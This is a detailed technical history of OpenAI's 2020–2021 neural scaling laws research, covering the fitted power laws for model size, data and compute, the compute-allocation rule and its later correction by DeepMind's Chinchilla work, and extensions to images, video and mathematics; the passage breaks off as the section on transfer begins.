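# OpenAI's scaling laws research, 2020 to 2021

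## What OpenAI measured in January 2020: loss falls as a power law

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data, or the computation spent on training. Researchers at OpenAI published three papers on such laws between January 2020 and February 2021. The first, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), gave the formulas for language. The other two extended them to images, video and mathematics, and to models trained on one dataset and then on another. The work influenced how AI companies planned their largest models, and several of the researchers later founded the AI company Anthropic.

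### The quantities involved

A language model is a program that assigns, at each position in a text, a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's dataset averaged 1.4 tokens per word, and its models used a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, and dataset size, D, is the number of training tokens.

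Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The model's loss is the average of this over text it did not train on, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, one that gave it a probability of one in ten would score 2.3, and one that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score 10.8. A loss of L nats means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens.

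Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For each token, prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. The papers report compute in petaflop-days, each 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If doubling a model from one million to two million parameters cuts its loss by 5%, doubling it from one billion to two billion also cuts the loss by 5%. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. This is useful mainly because researchers can fit the line to cheap experiments and extend it to predict the results of expensive ones, as long as the line stays straight.

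### Earlier measurements

Researchers had found such power laws before. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces power laws in data back to work by Cortes and colleagues in 1993, and credits the OpenAI group with the name "scaling laws". Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese technology company Baidu, ran a much broader study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They used roughly 50 years of processor time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large slices of data. Error fell as a power law in every domain, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, and a better network design reduced the error without changing the exponent. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) wrote error as a function of both model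 size and data size, using a sum of two power laws and a constant. They predicted full-scale results with an average error under 5% from networks with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez showed in a 2018 post, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They added that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but gave no formula for the prediction.

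### The design of the experiment

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the 2017 network design behind OpenAI's GPT models, in which the model can directly use any earlier token in the passage. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They were trained on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. The dataset contained 22.9 billion tokens, of which the researchers held back 660 million for testing. To measure the effect of limited data, they also trained models on subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

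Most runs lasted 250,000 steps. Each step updated the parameters once, using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, so a complete run processed about 131 billion tokens and went over the full dataset between five and six times. A complete run of the largest model would need about 14 petaflop-days by the six-operations rule.

The parameter count N excludes the embedding tables, which turn each token into a list of numbers before the rest of the network processes it. In a small model, these tables hold most of the parameters. A two-layer network of width 128 has 6.4 million parameters in its vocabulary table and about 393,000 outside the embedding tables. Models of different depths fell on different curves when the tables were counted, and excluding the tables merged those curves into one. Later researchers blamed the exclusion for part of an error in the paper's advice on how to allocate a compute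 budget.

### Three laws, one for each resource

Each law describes the loss when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. For model size, the researchers trained models of many sizes nearly to convergence on the whole dataset. For data, they trained a large, 36-layer model on each subset of the dataset and stopped when the loss on test text stopped falling. For compute, they estimated the loss achievable with a given amount of compute and the best model size for that amount, correcting for the fact that their training batches did not use compute most efficiently.

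| Scarce resource | Fitted loss, in nats | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model size, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Dataset size, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% | about 1 million times |

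The large constants depend on the vocabulary and how text is split into tokens, and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more because they determine how quickly loss falls. Under the first law, a model with a million parameters should reach a loss of about 4.0 nats, and one with a billion about 2.4. These losses correspond to choosing among about 55 and 11 equally likely tokens, respectively.

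Compute has the smallest exponent because it is split between extra parameters and extra tokens. Halving the loss through compute alone takes 2^20 times as much, or a little over a million. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" describes the returns as diminishing, but at the tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI had reported in 2018, compute would increase a millionfold in six years.

The power-law trend held across about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. Repeat runs with different random starting points differed in loss by about 0.02 nats, much less than the roughly 0.12 nats that doubling a billion-parameter model should take off its loss. Kaplan and colleagues also tried other curves, including logarithms, and found that power laws fitted much better. They left one-layer models out of the fits for model size and compute. For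 model size, they also left out the largest models, which had not finished converging, and reported that including the excluded points changed the fit only marginally.

### The joint law for model size and data

In practice both resources are limited, and the paper combines the first two laws in one equation:

L(N, D) = [ (Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D ]^αD

Here αN and αD are the exponents, and Nc and Dc are the constants. The first term in the brackets is the shortfall due to the model's limited size, and the second is the shortfall due to limited data. The larger term has the greater effect on the loss. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes, the two αDs cancel, and the formula reduces to the law for model size. With a model of unlimited size, it reduces to the law for data.

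Fitting the whole equation at once left αN at 0.076 but changed αD slightly, to 0.103. With the fitted values, growing a model from 100 million to a billion parameters on 22 billion tokens should lower its loss from 2.77 to 2.37 nats. On 220 million tokens, the same growth should lower it only from 3.28 to 3.22. The bigger model has too little text to learn from, so it begins to overfit, meaning it improves on its training text but not on new text.

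Kaplan and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing this form over simpler ones. First, changing how text is cut into tokens should multiply the loss by a constant, which Nc and Dc can absorb. Second, the formula has to reduce to the two single laws at the extremes. Third, overfitting comes from the random variation in a finite sample, and the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/D, so at large D the penalty for finite data should shrink the same way. D therefore appears in the equation as a plain fraction, while N carries an exponent. They called this third argument "more speculative" and relied instead on the quality of the fit.

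The fit was excellent except on the smallest dataset, where a single pass over the text took only 40 updates. According to the equation, the penalty from overfitting depends on N^0.74 divided by D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data to avoid it. By that rule, WebText2 was large enough for models of up to about a billion parameters. The paper's answer to a separate question, how much data makes the best use of a fixed compute budget, was later superseded. The equation has been used less than the single laws. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that researchers now mostly use the sum of a constant, a term for N and a term for D. That sum is close to what Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote in 2019.

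### Shape, architecture, text source and sample efficiency

The shape of a Transformer had very little effect on its loss. When Kaplan and colleagues held N fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by a few percent. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of OpenAI's GPT-2. Anyone planning a large model therefore no longer needed to search for the best shape.

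*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) offers a possible reason why a network's shape had little effect in the 2020 experiments. It splits the loss into one part that is inversely proportional to width and another that is inversely proportional to depth. For a fixed number of parameters, the sum is lowest when the width is about 64 times the depth, in one well-studied family of models. Any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5% of the loss that further scale could remove. So shape does matter in principle, and the 2020 experiments may have stayed near the minimum, although the 6-layer network, with a ratio above 700, was far from it.

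Architecture mattered more. The researchers compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. LSTMs did equally well on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction depends on something several hundred tokens back. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later measured the gap in compute. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times to reach a lower one. The lines therefore have different slopes, which is an exception, seemingly a rare one, to the rule from Baidu that better designs only shift the line. The refinements to the Transformer since 2017 that they tested gave about the same advantage at every scale. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters,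 so any estimate of the gap at the size of today's systems is an extrapolation.

The OpenAI group also tested its models on text unlike WebText2, including books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. Loss was somewhat higher on this text but fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2 as models grew. It could be predicted from the WebText2 loss alone. A large model partway through training and a small one that had finished did equally well on the other text if they did equally well on WebText2. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) supported this result but qualified it. They compared more than 6,000 snapshots of models in training and found that loss on one dataset predicts loss on another along a smooth curve. Changing the model's size or replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a quite different design, barely moved the curve, but changing the training data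 moved it a lot. The OpenAI researchers could not have seen this effect because they had trained all their models on a single collection.

Larger models also needed fewer examples. To reach a given loss, a very large model needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest model that could reach it. Many people would have guessed the reverse, since a larger model has more parameters to fit. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that big models "may be more important than big data", and therefore recommended spending most of any extra compute on model size.

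### The authors' caveats

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their scaling laws. They compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature in the same way for any gas, and hoped someone would find the underlying mechanics. They wrote that it is hard to know when to trust the scaling laws without such a theory.

There are now at least two explanations, and they conflict. The popular one, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes it, is that the power laws come from power laws already present in the data, such as the way a few words account for most of a text while most words are rare. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made a version of this precise in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how fast the correlation between two tokens in a body of text fades with the distance between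 them (an exponent β), and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as one sees more context (an exponent γ). A dataset of D tokens contains sampling noise of about 1/√D, which hides any weaker correlation, so a model can only learn to use context out to a distance that grows as D^(1/(2β)). The loss above its floor shrinks as that distance to the power −γ, so the data exponent should be γ/(2β), with no free parameters. The prediction matched training runs on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. These are small datasets, and the theory does not cover model size or compute, whose laws the 2020 paper called "especially mysterious".

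Liu and Gore argue instead that the text hardly affects the exponents. In their account, general features of the networks set the exponents at one third for data and model size and one sixth for compute, and the text only shifts the lines up or down. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing. Their values look much steeper than OpenAI's partly because they first subtract a floor from the loss, which the 2020 fits did not. The disagreement matters in practice because it bears on whether better data could ever make the line steeper. Hestness and colleagues had found very different slopes for speech, images and text, which seems to support the view that data affects the slope, but they used different measures of error in different domains, so the comparison is loose.

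The second caveat is that the lines cannot stay straight indefinitely. A pure power law approaches zero loss, which is impossible because text is not perfectly predictable. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports no bending at the top of the range it tested. But extended far enough, its compute law predicts a lower loss than its data law allows for the amount of text that such training would use. The two lines cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so the laws must break down there or earlier. The paper describes these figures as highly uncertain, by about a factor of ten in either direction.

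Their last warning was that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, just as an economy can grow smoothly while particular inventions arrive suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the later dispute over this. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, are absent in small models and appear suddenly past a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Steady improvement can look sudden if, for example, a task counts as solved only when ten tokens in a row are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 90%, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 11% to 35%.

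That explains some of the leaps, but probably not all of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports real jumps inside the network when it learns to attend to particular earlier tokens, and shows that researchers can bring out an ability early by altering a few of the components responsible. The timing is partly random, and larger models learn these patterns faster on average. If so, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps at different times, and even an accurate forecast of the loss may not predict which ability will appear next.

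## How to divide a compute budget between model size and data

Someone planning a large training run usually knows the compute budget first, as a number of chips for a number of weeks. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the budget fixes the product of the parameter count (N) and the token count (D). Doubling the size of the model therefore halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule for choosing between the two, which shaped the largest language models of the next two years. The rule put far too much of the budget into parameters, and the first explanation for this error was also mostly wrong.

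### Deriving the 2020 rule

The derivation starts from a formula for the loss of a model partway through training:

L(N, S) = (Nc / N)^αN + (Sc / Smin)^αS

The first term is the loss the model would reach if it were trained indefinitely. The second is the additional loss from stopping after a finite number of steps. The fitted exponents are 0.077 for model size and 0.76 for steps, with Nc at 6.5 × 10^13 parameters and Sc at 2,100 steps. With these values, a billion-parameter model would have a loss of 2.52 nats after 21,000 steps, 2.38 after 210,000, and 2.35 if trained indefinitely. The formula is useful for planning because the same constants fit models of all sizes.

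Smin is a corrected number of steps, and the correction concerns batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the parameters, so training needs fewer steps. Past a certain size the extra tokens add little. McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had described this trade-off in 2018 in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. If S is the number of steps needed to reach some loss and E the number of tokens, then

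(S / Smin − 1)(E / Emin − 1) = 1

where Smin and Emin are the fewest steps and the fewest tokens that could possibly suffice. The critical batch size is Emin divided by Smin. Training at that size takes twice the minimum of each, a reasonable compromise between time and compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that for language models it depends only on the loss reached, roughly as 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens. That comes to about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. Most of their own runs used about 524,000 whatever the loss, so they converted each run's steps and compute to what an ideal batch size would have needed.

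The next step brings in the budget. Since C = 6NBS, the number of steps is C / (6NB), and substituting this into the formula puts N in both terms. A larger model lowers the first term and, by leaving fewer steps, raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the balance point:

αN (Nc / N)^αN = αS (Sc / S)^αS

The second term should therefore be αN/αS times the first, or about 10% of it. For any compute budget, training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above its converged value.

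Solving for N gives a power law in C. The paper reports a predicted exponent of 0.71, although its fitted values imply 0.68. Reading the best model size off the training curves gave 0.73, the figure people quote. The rest of the increase in compute goes to more data, so D grows as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is 5.4 times larger and is trained on 1.9 times as many tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens go into larger batches, so the number of training steps hardly changes.

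Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss was close to converged, say within 2%. Compared with that practice, the rule called for 2.7 times as many parameters and about an eighth of the updates, and it used 65% less compute. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needed at most 20% more compute, which is convenient for developers. But because the compute needed changes so little near the ideal size, that size is hard to locate, and a small distortion in the measured losses can shift the estimate a long way.

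### Where the 2020 laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues saw that the rule could not hold indefinitely. Under their joint law, data must grow as N^0.74 to avoid overfitting, which works out to C^0.54 along the recommended path. Under the rule, data grows with only about half that exponent. With data growing that slowly, the data law implies that loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The two lines therefore cross near 10,000 petaflop-days, at a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. The researchers conjectured that a Transformer at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of the randomness of language.

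Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the same crossing in models of small images and suggested a more mundane reason. A model that sees each token once does not learn everything it could from that token, but larger models come closer. As models grow, their training curves should approach the limit set by the data law, and the compute curve would bend near the crossing to follow that limit. The best split between parameters and data might then change to follow the overfitting trend. If D grew as N^0.74, N would grow as C^0.57 and D as C^0.43.

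They had the direction right, but the more even split appeared in models far smaller than a trillion parameters, so it did not depend on any bend where the two laws cross. If data grows as C^0.5, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048, almost parallel to the compute law. Most of the contradiction probably came from the wrong allocation exponent and had little to do with the limits of language.

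### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size with four different training lengths and, at 1,500 levels of compute, picked the run with the lowest loss. The exponent for N was 0.50.
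- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the bottom of each curve of loss against size. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted all the final losses with L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. This gave 0.46.

All three methods indicate that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, whereas the 2020 rule gave compute exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens. Repeating the second method gave parameter exponents of 0.50 on another web dataset and 0.53 on computer code.

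The fitted formula was the weakest of the three methods. The uncertainty range for its exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow, and the formula favoured smaller models than the other two did. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of the data and refitted the formula. The refit gave an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

DeepMind then tested the prediction at full scale. Its largest language model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had been trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed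 about a quarter as much compute to run.

This comparison involved only one pair of large models, which differed in more than size. Chinchilla used a newer version of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, and that change alone lowers the loss somewhat. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, cleaner test with a budget of 10^21 operations, for which the 2020 rule recommends 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's first method 2.9 billion. They trained a model of roughly each size with the same settings, and the smaller one performed better.

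### Both rules applied to GPT-3's budget

GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training took 3.15 × 10^23 operations by the six-operations rule, or about 3,650 petaflop-days. That is within a factor of three of the crossing point. The table shows how each rule would split the same budget between model size and data. Apart from GPT-3's actual size and data, the figures were calculated for this report from the published formulas, using the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues for the losses.

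| Allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 rule | 310 billion | 170 billion | 0.5 | 2.03 |
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.01 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 | 1.99 |

The figures in the first row are for a batch near the critical size. With a much smaller batch, the 2020 rule gives about 520 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. GPT-3 was smaller than the rule implied and closer to the later optimum.

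About 1.82 nats of each loss would remain at any scale, so the small differences between the losses correspond to large differences in compute. According to the same formula, a well-divided budget could match the loss from GPT-3's allocation with about 60% of the compute, and the loss from the 2020 rule's allocation with about a third.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The rate normally rises during a warmup at the start of training, then falls gradually towards zero. The final decline noticeably improves the loss. The OpenAI group used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models, and treated the losses at intermediate points as the results of shorter runs. The rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than they would have been if the schedule had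 been set to end there. DeepMind showed that a schedule more than 25% longer than the training run clearly worsens the loss, but it did not show that this changes the best split between parameters and data.

Two studies tested DeepMind's explanation in 2024, and neither supports it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to leaving the embedding tables out of the parameter count. Those tables make up a large share of the parameters only in small models, so the 2020 count understated both the size and the compute of small models, by a factor that shrank as models grew. An error that shrinks both quantities by the same factor pushes the exponent relating them towards 1. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's fitted formula to simulate models in the 2020 size range, and when they left out the embeddings, as the 2020 count did, the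 exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five models, all under 5 million parameters, and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Matching the schedule to each run's length raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation predicts a fall.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) ran more than 900 training runs with models of up to 900 million parameters, a scale close to OpenAI's. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then removed the suspected causes of the discrepancy one after another. The table shows the exponent for model size after each change, on a dataset resembling OpenAI's and on a broader crawl of the web.

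| Cumulative change | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's final result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In OpenAI's models it probably used the same weights as the input embedding table, which may be why the researchers left it out. Looking up a token in the input table takes almost no computation, but producing 50,000 scores takes a substantial amount. This layer held 94% of the relevant parameters in the smallest model Porian and colleagues trained and 8% in the largest.

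In 2020, every model had a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have finished training before the warmup ended, but they had to run longer than was efficient to complete it. This made small budgets appear to need more data than they did. At larger budgets, the ideal amount of data then appeared to grow slowly. The batch size of 524,000 tokens caused a similar problem, because a small model reached its ideal amount of data after only a few hundred updates.

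The table starts near 0.86, close to OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88. OpenAI's correction for batch size lowered that to the well-known 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they tuned the optimiser but kept the old compute count and the old warmup. OpenAI's correction had therefore already removed much of the error caused by the optimiser settings, and the remaining gap to 0.50 comes mainly from how the output layer was counted and from the warmup.

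The two 2024 studies differ over how much of the error the parameter count explains. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of it to the parameter count, while in the larger experiment the warmup accounts for a substantial share. The larger experiment deserves more weight because it measured real training at close to the original scale, whereas their simulation assumed that every small model had trained well. In both studies, the parameter count is the largest single cause and learning-rate decay barely affects the split. Decay does lower the loss, which explains why DeepMind's evidence looked persuasive. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still repeats the older explanation that the error came from early, non-converged training.

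OpenAI's researchers had come close to identifying the problem. In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues reported trying many learning-rate schedules on a 3-million-parameter model and finding the choice "mostly irrelevant". But they were comparing final losses, while the allocation rule depends on runs that stop early. In their list of caveats, they acknowledged that they had not tried higher learning rates for such short runs and might have failed to tune some setting that affects scaling. The list does not include the warmup or the output layer.

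The 2020 rule came from measurements that were sound for the way OpenAI trained its models and counted their size. Nobody has found faulty code behind the rule, and other researchers using different software and a newer model design reproduced both the raw and the corrected exponents. The error was extending the measurements from small models, where OpenAI's training and counting choices mattered a great deal, to large ones, where they do not.

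### How firm the new rule is

Later work supports the near-equal exponents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated DeepMind's results using different versions of the parameter counts, then using counts with deliberate errors. The main conclusions held up under fairly large errors. The most damaging errors added a constant to the counts or varied systematically with model size, much as leaving out an embedding table does.

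The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less secure. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues point out in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) that many later studies trained all their models at one ratio or only a few. Parameters and tokens then rise together, so their effects on the loss cannot be separated in the fit. Of 24 published designs the team tested for this problem, 13 failed. DeepMind's passed easily. Some of the apparent support for 20 to 1 comes from experiments that could not have shown a different ratio.

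The formula may also need changing. In *Skaling*, a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that DeepMind's sum of separate terms for N and D becomes inaccurate when a model has far too much or too little data for its size. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power before adding the irreducible loss, so that the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model, as it did in OpenAI's 2020 equation. On their own set of training runs, this cut the error in predicting much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another group's data, the error at that range fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%. The choice of formula matters greatly for planning, because the ideal ratios of data to model size predicted by the two formulas diverge with scale and differ a hundredfold for today's largest training runs.

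The ideal ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how many developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

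## Tests on images, video and mathematics, and on transfer between datasets

The January 2020 results came entirely from text, so the smooth curves might have been specific to language. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues reported similar experiments on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems.

The images were about 100 million web photographs, shrunk to 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side. Each pixel has three colour values, each treated as one token, so an 8×8 image is a sequence of 192 tokens and a 32×32 image is one of 3,072. The model predicts the tokens in order, as a language model does with text. For video, the researchers took about 100 hours of clips and compressed each frame into 256 codes. A program generated the mathematics problems. The networks were again Transformers. Their ideal width was 5 to 10 times the depth for images and mathematics, compared with about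 100 times for language.

### Irreducible and reducible loss

Most of the new curves flattened as models grew, so a pure power law did not fit. Henighan and colleagues added a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x0 / x)^αx

Here x is model size, compute or dataset size, and x0 and αx are fitted separately for each kind of data. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. The second term is the reducible loss, which follows a power law.

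Their interpretation of the two terms relies on an identity from information theory. Cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the data, which is its built-in unpredictability, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Its entropy is 0.61 nats per toss, and a model that gives heads a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The divergence is the difference of 0.08, which a better model could remove, but no model could get a loss below 0.61.

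On this reading, L∞ estimates the entropy of the images themselves, and the reducible loss estimates what the model has yet to learn. This assumes that a Transformer with unlimited data, size and compute would reproduce the true distribution exactly. If the network design or the training method left some permanent error, L∞ would include that error too.

The table gives the results per image. The third column follows from the fitted formulas.

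| Image size | Irreducible loss, in nats | Reducible loss at 1 petaflop-day, in nats | Petaflop-days to come within 1 nat of the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8×8 | 602 | 4 | 1,900 |
| 16×16 | 2,026 | 43 | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| 32×32 | 6,806 | 440 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

A near-perfect model of 8×8 images would take about half the compute of GPT-3. For 32×32 images, it would take about 7 × 10^22 times GPT-3's compute. The 32×32 estimate is very sensitive to the scaling exponent. If the exponent were 0.11 instead of 0.10, with the loss at one petaflop-day unchanged, the required compute would fall by a factor of about 250.

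Some evidence suggests that the floors for small images are real. Henighan and colleagues estimated them from the trend in dataset size as well as the trend in compute. For 8×8 images, the dataset trend gave 599 nats and the compute trend gave 602. For 16×16 images, the estimates were 2,013 and 2,023. Two different extrapolations would be unlikely to agree so well if the floors were an accident of the fit.

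But the mathematics results show that a fitted constant is not always entropy. Each problem has one right answer, so the entropy of the answers is zero. On problems harder than those in training, the fits still gave floors of 0.14 nats for compute and 0.28 nats for model size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct another network's internal activity. A large enough autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor, but the curves fitted much worse without one. They suspect that part of the activity is close to unstructured noise.

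For language, Henighan and colleagues could not find a floor in the loss, even with GPT-3's results, so they fitted a pure power law with an exponent of 0.07 for model size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows that leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two on six models from Pythia, a family of openly published language models. The OpenAI figure probably has the same problem. Language therefore looks slower to improve than images, whose exponents ran from 0.13 to 0.24, partly because only the image fits subtracted a floor.

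### The same C^0.7 everywhere

In every domain, the best model size for a compute budget C grew roughly as C^0.7, with fitted exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. The researchers had not expected such similar exponents from such different data, and took them as a sign that the scaling pattern found in language models was general.

Later work lowered the exponent for language to about 0.5 and also revised the one for images. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, applied the fixed-budget method from the Chinchilla study to pixel models. They found that at 32×32 pixels, model size should grow more slowly with compute than OpenAI had estimated, and that the best models needed over 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text. At higher resolutions, model size should grow faster. The best split of compute between model size and data therefore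 seems to depend on the type of data. The 2020 experiments used the same 3,000-step warmup and the same way of counting parameters in every domain, which may explain some of the agreement between their exponents.

### Classification, captions and harder problems

A falling loss on pixels is of little use in itself, so Henighan and colleagues also tested their models of 32×32-pixel images on classification. They replaced the output layer with a classifier and trained the whole network further on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They compared the results with those of identical networks without pre-training, which overfitted. Pre-training hardly helped the smallest models. For the rest, classification error kept falling as a power law as models grew, well past the size of about 10 million parameters at which the pixel loss had nearly levelled off.

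They explain this by suggesting that much of what matters about an image's content lies in the "last few bits" above the floor. The loss above the floor was larger than that phrase implies. By their formula, going from 10 million to 400 million parameters cuts it by nearly 40%, from about 650 to 400 nats per image. The curve still looks flat because the floor is so high that the total pixel loss falls by only about 3%. They also suggest a second explanation, that pre-training strongly protects against overfitting.

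Pixel loss is still an imperfect guide to usefulness. Yan and colleagues found that the best balance of model size and data depends on the goal, with data needing to grow three to five times faster for completing half-finished images than for classifying images. Forecasts for a single goal can be very accurate. The researchers predicted 46.39% classification accuracy for a run with five times more compute than their experiments, and got 46.41%.

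The second experiment estimated how many words a picture is worth. Henighan and colleagues measured how much better a model predicted a caption when it had the image instead of a blank one, and found a difference of about 8 nats. The model's loss on caption text was about 3.4 nats per word, so a 32×32 image was worth two to three words.

A model that hasn't been trained on blank images predicts captions badly when given one, which makes real images seem more informative than they are. The researchers therefore first trained their models on an even mixture of real and blank images. Without this step, the measured value of an image was about twice as large. The value also rose slowly with model size, and many web captions have little to do with their pictures, so the result reflects these models and captions more than pictures in general.

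In the third experiment, models were trained on mathematics problems up to difficulty level 10 and tested on problems up to level 19. Larger models did better on the hard problems, but a large and a small model with the same loss on the training problems did about equally well at every level, including those above 10. This means size improved performance on unfamiliar problems only by improving it on familiar ones. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same pattern with unfamiliar kinds of text. The result is some evidence against the idea that bigger networks generalise in a different way, although it covers one narrow family of problems and models far smaller than today's.

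### How much data pre-training is worth

In those tests of unfamiliar text and harder problems, the models received no further training. In practice, developers usually fine-tune a model trained on a large general dataset by training it further on a small specialised one. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues tried to measure how much specialised data the general training replaces.

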